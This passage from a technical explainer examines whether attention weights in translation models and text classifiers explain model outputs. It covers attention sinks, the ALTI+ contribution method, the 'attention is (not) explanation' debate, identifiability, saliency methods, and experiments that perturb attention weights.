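Their comparisons between languages are also doubtful, because they report entropies (a measure of spread) of 6.50 to 6.89 bits, while the maximum for a sentence of their average length is about 4.5 bits. The breakdown by token type does not depend on these calculations. It does not include value vectors, but Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, found near-zero vectors for the end-of-sentence token in M2M, a similar model for 100 languages. The sink in NLLB-200 probably works the same way.

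A sink this large can reverse the conclusion drawn from an alignment score. Suppose a cited passage makes up 20 of 100 input tokens and receives a total weight of 0.10, half the uniform baseline of 0.20, while the end-of-sentence token receives 0.83. Removing the end-of-sentence token and rescaling the other weights raises the passage's total to 0.10/0.17 = 0.59, almost three times the baseline. The filtered score is better for comparing passages, but it no longer shows that the decoder gave little weight to any of them at that step. Mutisya and Mugane recommend reporting both scores.

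### Sinks that do carry something

Some researchers argue that sinks are useful. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, with similar attention patterns. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other had value vectors of normal length and added much the same vector to every position that attended to it, which they call broadcasting.

They then altered the sinks and measured the change in the model's final representation of the image. Setting the value vector to zero made little difference for the near-null sinks but a large one for the broadcasting sinks. But replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with one from a different image changed little, so most of what it broadcast was not specific to the image.

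Blocking attention to a near-null sink was also disruptive, because the weight had to go to other positions. A token can therefore affect the output without supplying any information. This complicates occlusion tests, since removing such a token may change the output only by redirecting its weight.

In language models, even a short value vector can affect predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens. When they shrank it towards zero, Llama's predictions steadily got worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà saw a possible parallel in translation, where the encoder's vectors for the final tokens pointed away from all the others. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that some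 sinks mark all the tokens that attend to them with a common vector, which later layers use to tell groups of tokens apart. They present this as an addition to the null-position account that covers sinks appearing later in a text.

According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), punctuation marks do not always just absorb spare attention weight, because they often gather context from the tokens before them. To identify tokens that do only absorb spare weight, the paper recommends looking for a high weight combined with a short value vector.

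The same check would help with a T5 model that translates sign language from video. In almost every clip, the model's cross-attention peaks at uninformative frames near the end. *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation* (2025), which describes the model, proposes that it uses these frames to store crucial information about the translation. The same peak would appear if the frames served as a null position, so attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

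### Merged attention in T5Gemma 2

In a standard cross-attention head, the weights on the source must sum to one, which creates the need for a source sink. T5Gemma 2 relaxes this constraint with merged attention, which applies one softmax to the input and the output so far. A head can then put all its weight on the output so far when the source isn't useful. Because the total weight on the source can vary between steps, it is a rough indicator of reliance on the source. It is still flawed, because value vectors differ and a sink can form on either side. Zhang and colleagues report that merging lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points.

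In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) add 1 to the softmax denominator in a modified T5Gemma 2, so the weights can sum to less than one. If three positions all have a comparison score of −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while the modified version gives each 0.017, a total of 0.05. A head can then take almost nothing from any position, and a weight reflects how well a position matches in absolute terms as well as relative to the others.

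### Weight on a position and weight on its word

Every encoder layer mixes in context, so even a large contribution from a position may not come from the word at that position. Ferrando and colleagues estimated how much mixing occurs in two translation models. In their six-layer German–English model, 41% of a final encoder vector came from the token at its own position. In M2M, which has twelve encoder layers, the share was just over 47%. If all of a head's contribution comes from the position of "Haus", and 41% of the vector at that position comes from "Haus" itself, then 59% of the contribution comes from other words.

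A token can contribute only a small share of its own final vector and still be identifiable from it. Ferrando and colleagues cite an earlier study of an encoder-only model in which a token contributed only about 10% to its final vector but could be identified from it 93% of the time.

Gu and colleagues show how a model can use information from positions that receive no weight. They ran an image and a question together through five encoder layers of T5Gemma 2, then deleted 80% of the image vectors. The decoder could not attend to the deleted positions, yet the fine-tuned model kept at least 90% of the score of the version without deletion on questions about charts and about text in photographs. Part of the explanation is that much of an image is irrelevant to any one question. But the five layers had already mixed information across positions, so the remaining vectors could also contain information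 from the deleted ones.

An alignment score for a cited passage is blurred in the same way, because positions inside the passage also contain information from the question and other passages. Papi and colleagues measured the effect of this mixing in speech models.

### What the decoder already knows

When cross-attention adds little to the residual stream, the prediction may depend almost entirely on the target prefix, which the stream already carries. Ferrando and colleagues developed a method called ALTI+ to trace contributions from both the source and the prefix. It first writes the vector $y$ that leaves a cross-attention block as a sum of parts $T_j$, one for each encoder position and one for the residual stream. These parts include the attention weights, the value vectors and the layer's rescaling. A part contributes more the closer it is to the whole:

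$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1\big)} ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the residual stream supplies (3, 0) and one source position supplies (1, 1), so that $y$ is (4, 1). The numerators are 3 and 2, which gives the residual stream a share of 0.6 and the source position 0.4. A part that points against the output gets zero.

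ALTI+ then divides the residual stream's share among the prefix tokens, using the same calculation for the decoder's self-attention. To get from encoder positions back to source words, it multiplies the cross-attention shares by a matrix $C_{\text{enc}}$ that records how much each source word contributed to each encoder vector. The source contributions $R$ build up from one decoder layer to the next:

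$$R^{(\ell)} = C^{(\ell)}_{\text{prefix}}\, R^{(\ell-1)} + C^{(\ell)}_{\text{source}}\, C_{\text{enc}} .$$

Suppose 30% of every decoder vector comes from the source after one layer, and the next layer takes 20% of its output from cross-attention and 80% from those vectors. The source share is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, and the prefix accounts for the remaining 0.56. The first term, 0.8 × 0.3, is source information that earlier layers had already put into the decoder's vectors, and the second, 0.2, is what the current layer adds.

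In the fifth layer of the German–English model, the contributions from cross-attention had an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 41.4% for vector lengths and 47.7% for weights. The end-of-sentence token almost disappeared from the resulting heatmaps. In nearly every layer, the residual stream's share tended to be larger when that token received more weight.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model uses the token to skip the source. However, the correlation is partly built into the method, because the shares in a block sum to one and weight on a near-zero vector automatically leaves a larger share for the residual stream. The correlation confirms how the null position works, but it is not independent evidence that the predicted word depended on the prefix.

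The split between source and prefix also varies with the language. When M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, the source contributed much less than it did for French or Spanish. The source's contribution did not drop in this way when M2M translated from Zulu or Xhosa into English. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a poorly learned language makes the model use the source less, much as it does when it hallucinates.

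ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks and the final step that turns the decoder's last vector into word probabilities. Its contribution shares are therefore the same whichever candidate for the next word it is used to explain. In the Eiffel Tower example, it could estimate how much the cited passage contributed to the decoder's state, but not whether the passage favoured "1889" over "1887".

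## When attention weights count as an explanation

Contribution measures such as ALTI+ describe what enters the decoder's internal state, but people who look at a heatmap usually want to know why the model gave its output. In 2019 researchers began to argue over whether attention weights can explain this. Most of the experiments used text classifiers, which assign a single label to a text.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

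An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. In other settings, mistaking plausibility for faithfulness is dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a convincing explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may take it for the model's actual reasoning.

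Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement and human labels as tests of faithfulness. This excludes the alignment error rate, which compares attention with links that people drew. If a model mistranslates a word because of another word in the sentence, a faithful explanation has to point to that other word, even though no annotator would link the two.

Every heatmap also depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In "not bad", the contribution of "bad" depends on "not", which separate scores for the two words cannot show.

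### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights are faithful. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If they explain it, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In standard recurrent models, the weights often fail on both counts.
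4. So the weights do not provide a meaningful explanation of what these models predict.

Their main model has a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They trained it on seven two-way classification tasks (including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries), on question answering, and on SNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

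One study compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance to the prediction. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The study ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

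| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Type of anaemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
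| SNLI, entailment | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Across all tasks, average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler one. Jain and Wallace suspected that context mixing causes the difference.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary, and this noise could lower τ. But it should lower every comparison equally, and gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, on average by more than 0.2. (SNLI was an exception for leave-one-out.)

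For the second premise, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly affected the prediction, even when one word had received most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde\alpha$ that would leave the prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \big|\hat y_c(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y_c(\hat\alpha)\big| \le \epsilon .$$

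Here $\hat\alpha$ are the original weights and $c$ runs over the possible labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste". Moving the weight to other words, mainly "was", left the predicted score at 0.01.

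Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis.

### Erasing what the attention layer reads

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights identify the important vectors among those the attention layer receives, a weaker standard than identifying important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings.

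Erasing the vector with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. But the effect was usually small. For 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision of the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences.

They then erased vectors one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking puts the vectors behind the decision first, so the decision should change after few erasures. Ranking by attention weight took fewer erasures than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In some recurrent models, the decision didn't change until most of the text's vectors had been erased.

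As in Jain and Wallace's tests, the encoder made a large difference. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder mixed in only neighbouring words, and sooner still without an encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

### The reply: an explanation need not be the only one

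Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained model's attention weights cannot be set independently, because training adjusts the component that computes them together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single score. The search unsurprisingly succeeded, but it did not produce a model that would attend in this way.

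Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", so finding a second explanation does not make the one attention provides false. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "a waste of time", either phrase might justify a negative label. An explanation that highlights "was" looks much worse. But in a recurrent model, the vector at "was" can contain the sentiment of the whole sentence. The weight may then correctly show which vector the model used, but mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the word itself mattered.

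"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only slightly on two news tasks (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934) but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. The paper excludes the news tasks from further tests on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

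Another test measures how much attention weights vary between models trained from different random starting points. The weights varied little for short film reviews (SST) but a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

Their third test gives the weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word without context. If the weights identify informative words, the simpler classifier should benefit. The table shows its F1 scores:

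| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTM comes from the fourth test, which trains a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, training minimises

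$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the difference between predictions that Jain and Wallace also used, and KL is another measure of distance between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. Such models exist. They reached average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51 while predictions moved by only 0.014 to 0.036, and their F1 scores matched the originals. At the same change in prediction, though, their weights differed less from the original than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

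Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor scores in the table's last row as evidence that ordinary training makes attention weights reflect which words matter. That seems right, but the adversarial LSTM itself scored 0.905 on IMDb, as good as the original, even though its weights helped the simple classifier less than equal weights did. An LSTM can therefore classify well while attending to positions whose words are uninformative. The third test shows that attention tends to favour useful words, but not that the LSTM's prediction depends on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

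### Why some classifiers tolerate other weights

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain this tolerance with a short calculation. The final layer of these classifiers is linear until its last step, so the score it computes is a weighted average of the scores that each vector $h_i$ would get alone:

$$W \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (W h_i + b) .$$

If three vectors have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, any attention weights will give a weighted average between 1.9 and 2.1. Tutek and Šnajder found this pattern in a recurrent model. In one sentence they examined, most of the vectors gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence, because the encoder had already spread the relevant information across them.

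Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty for moving a word's vector away from its original embedding. Replacing the attention weights with equal ones lowered F1 on IMDb by 56.2 points in these models, compared with 10.0 without the penalty. With the learned weights in place, the penalty reduced F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. The weights matter more in such a model, although Tutek and Šnajder do not claim that this makes them fully reliable.

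Whether attention weights count as an explanation also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) note that when a classifier reads a single text, the weight on a word does not depend on any question or second sentence, and they describe attention in this case as a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. When they shuffled the attention weights of trained models, accuracy fell by 5.1 points from 90.7% on IMDb, by 41.0 points from 75.7% on SNLI, and by 67.8 points from 96.1% on one set of bAbI questions, and translation quality also fell sharply.

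Jain and Wallace's finding about shuffled weights therefore does not extend to every task. Still, a large drop in performance after shuffling shows only that the weights matter as a whole, not that the word with the highest weight matters most. In Jain and Wallace's results, attention agreed with gradients no better on SNLI and question answering, which depend on attention, than on classification.

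### Different weights, identical output

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the alternative weights gave almost the same prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that different weights can also give exactly the same output from an attention head. Suppose a head reads three positions and the third value vector happens to be the average of the other two:

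$$v_3 = \tfrac{1}{2} v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} v_2 .$$

If the third value vector is the average of the first two, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same output, even though one heatmap shows the head ignoring the third position and the other shows it attending only to that position. Everything after the head is also identical, so nobody could recover the weights from the head's output. Brunner and colleagues call such weights non-identifiable.

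Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but this does not remove the problem. The weights (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) also give identical outputs. In general, one can add to the weights any vector $u$ that satisfies

$$\sum_j u_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j u_j = 0,$$

as long as no weight becomes negative. The first condition keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the sum at one. For $n$ positions and value vectors with $d_v$ dimensions, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent choices of $u$. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so an input of 100 tokens leaves at least 35. Because all softmax weights are positive, a small enough step in any of these directions is always possible.

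For inputs of up to 65 tokens, which includes most single sentences, the proof does not guarantee that alternative weights exist, and they arise only by coincidence, as in the example. Long passages and speech recordings exceed this limit. The proof also gives little information about how far the weights can move. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the weights can change a lot only when that position's value vector is close to an average of other value vectors.

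The proof leaves out how the model computes its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this step and finds that identifiability also depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. For example, two positions with the same key get the same weight whatever the query is, so the head cannot produce many of the alternative weights.

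Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, if $v_1$ and $v_2$ point in different directions, that part is a multiple of (1, 1, −2). Removing it turns both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In BERT, effective attention equals raw attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and differs from it increasingly as inputs get longer. It also removes the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which fits the finding that this token's vector is short.

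Effective attention can contain negative weights, which are hard to interpret as shares. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) modified the correction so that the weights still sum to one, and offered a proof that none can be negative, but the proof is wrong. With one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 10 and original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04.

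Even without this difficulty, effective attention discards information that an explanation may need. The weights (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) give the same output for the current input but make it depend on different positions. If only the third value vector changed, the head's output would change with it under the first set of weights and stay the same under the second. Effective attention is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both cases, which hides this difference. So although non-identifiability means that the output does not reveal the weights, the weights the model used can still show something about what the output depends on.

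### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask in *The elephant in the interpretability room* why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. Most of the studies in the debate want to know which input words mattered most, and they implicitly assume that the explanation is for a developer who needs it to be faithful. Saliency methods address that question directly. They typically follow the computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by comparing it with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. Computing them usually takes one extra backward pass through the network.

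A gradient alone measures sensitivity, which differs from how much a word contributed. Suppose a model computes $3a + b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. The output is more sensitive to $a$, but all of it comes from $b$. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. For a word with embedding $x_i$ and a model output $f$, the same calculation is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i .$$

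Integrated gradients refines the basic gradient method by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real text. Occlusion methods, such as leave-one-out, need no gradient. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that removing words may change the output simply because the shortened text looks unlike anything in the training data. They also concede that a list of word scores explains a complex model only in a very narrow sense.

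Saliency methods also often disagree with one another. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five of them and found that in most cases none agreed. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports especially low agreement for Transformers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of their top-ranked words at the same rank. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found similar inconsistency in text summarisation. Its attention rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with those from DeepLIFT, which traces changes from a reference input through the network, but only 0.1 with those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered texts.

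The methods can disagree without all being wrong, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and a method can measure one well without matching the other. But a developer who switches from attention to saliency still has to choose a method and test it.

### What is left of the two premises

Agreement with other measures has turned out to be a weak test of attention. If gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT rank words differently, attention cannot match them all, and a low correlation with one of them does not show that attention is unfaithful. Both *Order in the Court* and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* reject rank correlation as a test for this reason. The contrast between encoders is still informative, because Jain and Wallace used the same measures throughout and found much higher agreement when the encoder did not mix words. Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern with erasure,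 which does not rely on agreement.

The other premise, that different weights should change the prediction, holds in a weaker form. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, finding one alternative set of weights that gives the same prediction does not refute an explanation. But if nearly any weights would give the same prediction, the model's particular weights cannot explain why it made that prediction rather than another. This varies by model and task, so researchers have to check each time. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a single counterexample can disqualify almost any method.

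Some evidence suggests that large differences in weight are informative. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the model's output. In a bidirectional LSTM with Bahdanau-style attention, higher-ranked vectors consistently tended to carry more. When weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable, which fits Serrano and Smith's observation about close weights. However, these results are averages over a dataset, and they concern the encoder's vectors, not the words at those positions.

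### From one label to many tokens

Jain and Wallace left out models that generate text, partly because they thought people want explanations more often for classification than for translation. Several parts of the argument change when a decoder replaces the classifier.

A decoder's queries depend on the text generated so far, so its attention is not a fixed gate on the input. Vashishth and colleagues note that their account of classifiers does not apply here. It is also harder to choose which outcome to measure. A changed decision is meaningful with five labels, but with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, a tiny disturbance may replace one word with a synonym. Serrano and Smith consider changed decisions too coarse a signal for translation. Researchers can measure the change in a token's probability instead, but then they have to decide how large a change counts.

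Transformers add a difficulty because they have several layers. In a classifier with one attention layer, researchers can change the weights while every vector that enters the layer stays the same. In a decoder, changing the weights in the second layer also changes the queries, and hence the weights, in the third. Bastings and Filippova cite an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping everything else constant. This objection seems too strict for a single-layer classifier, but it is stronger for a decoder, where later layers may compensate for the change or amplify it.

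Tests that change cross-attention weights can also miss information that reaches a token through the prefix, the text the decoder has already written. Suppose a system writes "The tower opened in 1889 and has attracted visitors since 1889." It may take the first date from the cited passage and copy the second from its own sentence. If the prefix is held fixed, changing the cross-attention weights at the second date would then have little effect, even though the date originally came from the passage. If the decoder instead continues freely after the change, one different word early in the answer can alter every later query, and the two answers may soon have no matching tokens to compare.

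## Translation tests that change the weights or the input

A model makes causal use of something if changing only that thing changes the output. Translation researchers have tested for this in three ways. Removing cross-attention tests whether the output depends on it at all, replacing the attention weights tests whether the output depends on those particular weights, and deleting source words tests whether the output depends on those words.

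These tests can give different results for the same output word. A decoder may need cross-attention to produce "accessible" but still produce it under many different attention weights, because several encoder vectors contain information about the German word "verfügbar". In that case, deleting "verfügbar" from the source sentence would change the translation, but moving weight away from its position would not.

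### Equal and shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues replaced the attention weights in recurrent English–German models with equal weights, either throughout training and testing or only in testing. They also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The table gives the resulting BLEU scores for models with Bahdanau-style attention:

| Weights | Image captions (Multi30k) | News Commentary |
|---|---|---|
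| Learned | 31.3 | 12.6 |
| Equal in training and testing | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| Equal in testing only | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled in testing | 1.6 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the decoder receives the same average of the encoder's vectors at every step. A model trained that way still translates captions passably, even though it can't give some source positions more weight than others. It does much worse on news, perhaps because an average over a longer sentence is less useful.

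The second and third rows use the same weights, but their caption scores differ by 19 points. Most of the loss from switching to equal weights at test time therefore comes from giving the decoder vectors it never learned to use. The remaining loss of 10.4 points is a better estimate of how much selective attention contributes. It may still understate how much the original model relies on its weights, because a model trained with equal weights can learn to encode the source differently.

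Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in a Transformer, extending the shuffling by one layer at a time. Changes to cross-attention and to the first decoder layer did the most harm. They say this is because such changes almost stop information flowing from encoder to decoder. But shuffled cross-attention still delivers source information, though from the wrong positions.

BLEU scores for whole translations cannot show which words needed the weights, because one early error can spoil the rest of a sentence.

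### Changing the weights for one word at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by altering the weights for one output word at a time, so errors could not build up. Their German–English model had a two-layer recurrent network and a single attention head. They first ran the model normally on the test sentences, then went back to each step, changed the weights for that step only and checked whether the model still produced the same word.

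The translations contained 139,465 tokens. Function words made up 68% of them, a category that here includes punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as well as words such as "the" and "is". The other 32% were content words. The table shows the share of words that stayed the same after each change:

| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new position on top | 33% | 6% |
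| Equal weight on every position | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed, the others rescaled | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| All weight on the encoder's last position | 20% | 2% |
| All weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread equally | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues treat the first three changes as contradictory explanations because they no longer single out the position that originally had the most weight. If the output word stays the same under any of them, the original weights cannot explain it. By this standard, attention fails for 68% of function words and 21% of content words, or about 53% of all tokens. These are minimum figures, since other changes to the weights might leave more words the same. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot reliably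 explain a translation model's decisions.

For 79% of content words, all three contradictory changes altered the output. Keeping only the position with the highest weight preserved 83% of them, and adding the others back at equal weight raised this by just three percentage points. So for most content words, that one position supplies nearly everything the decoder needs from the source at that step.

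Function words behave differently from content words. About half stay the same when the source position with the most attention weight is removed. Keeping only that position preserves 71% of function words, a smaller share than for content words, and spreading the remaining weight equally over the source sentence raises this to 86%. Many function words seem to need some general information about the source, but not from one particular position.

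The results also vary within each class. Among content words, at least one contradictory change preserved "bit" 88% of the time, "course" 87%, "thank" 83% and "states" 73%. Phrases such as "a little bit", "of course" and "United States" make these words easy to predict from the prefix. The figure was 37% for "really" and 29% for "just". Among function words, it ranged from 96% for the "'t" of "don't" to 42% for "this". Ferrando and Costa-jussà's example of "ladies and gentlemen" also shows that the prefix can make a content word predictable.

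The decoder still produced the end-of-sentence marker 94% of the time. Citing earlier work, Moradi and colleagues suggest that the decoder tracks the translation's length in its internal state. They therefore advise against using attention weights to explain why a translation stopped too early.

### A changed position is not a changed word

In an example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translates "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen" and puts most of its attention weight on "verfügbar" when writing "accessible". When they removed all weight from that position and gave "alle" the most, the model still wrote "accessible".

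They take this as a sign that the original heatmap is misleading. But "alle" stands directly before "verfügbar", and the encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector at "alle" probably contains information about its neighbour. The output may therefore have depended on "verfügbar" under both sets of weights, even though the experiment shows that the decoder didn't need the vector at that word's position.

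Context mixing can also make the share of preserved content words overstate the evidence against attention. A word may be preserved because a neighbouring vector provides the same information, and in that case a reader who used the original heatmap to identify the source word would still have been right.

### States the decoder never met in training

Altered weights can give the decoder a vector unlike any it received in training. The clearest case is setting all weights to zero, because weights that sum to one practically never produce a vector of zeros. No content words stayed the same after this change, and the only function words that did were commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder predicts commas very well without attention.

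Their counts allow another explanation. The translations contain 8,582 commas, which make up 9% of all function words, the same share that survived. A decoder that output a comma for every empty vector would produce exactly this result without predicting anything about the sentence.

Putting all the weight on the encoder's last position may have a similar effect. Doing so preserved 99% of end-of-sentence markers and 98% of full stops, but only 18% of occurrences of "is". The last encoder vector mostly represents the end of the source sentence, so it may make the decoder write the tokens that belong at the end of a sentence.

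If a word stays the same when the attention weights are changed, the decoder probably didn't need the original weights to produce it, unless the word is the decoder's default output for unfamiliar input. If the word changes, either the decoder needed the original weights or the unfamiliar vector disrupted decoding. The 68% of function words that stayed the same are therefore firmer evidence than the 79% of content words that changed.

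There is still some reason to trust the content-word result. Putting all the weight on the top position also gives the model unusual weights, yet most content words stayed the same. But this changes little where the weights were already concentrated, so it does not rule out that unusual weights disrupted the model in the other tests.

### Training a decoder to depend on its weights

In a later paper, Moradi and colleagues turned the three contradictory changes into a score. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, define faithfulness as the share of output tokens that change under every one of them:

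$$F = \frac{\text{tokens that change in all three tests}}{\text{all tokens}} .$$

Without special training, their German–English model scored 76% on content words and 32% on function words, and a Czech–English model scored 78% and 33%. These figures fit the earlier results, though this version of the shuffling test made it harder to argue against attention as an explanation, because the weights were reshuffled until the output changed.

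They then trained the models to score higher. Let $\hat y_t$ be the word that the model chooses with its own weights, and $\tilde\alpha_t^{(k)}$ the weights after change $k$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k \log p\big(\hat y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \tilde\alpha_t^{(k)}\big) .$$

The logarithm falls as the probability of the original word falls, so the second term rewards a model for making that word less likely when its attention weights change. The reward stops growing once the logarithm reaches −2.5, a probability of about 8%. Training with both terms from the start worked poorly because the model first had to learn to translate, so Moradi and colleagues began with an ordinary trained model.

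| | Content words | Function words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, ordinary training | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German–English, with the added term | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |
| Czech–English, ordinary training | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech–English, with the added term | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |

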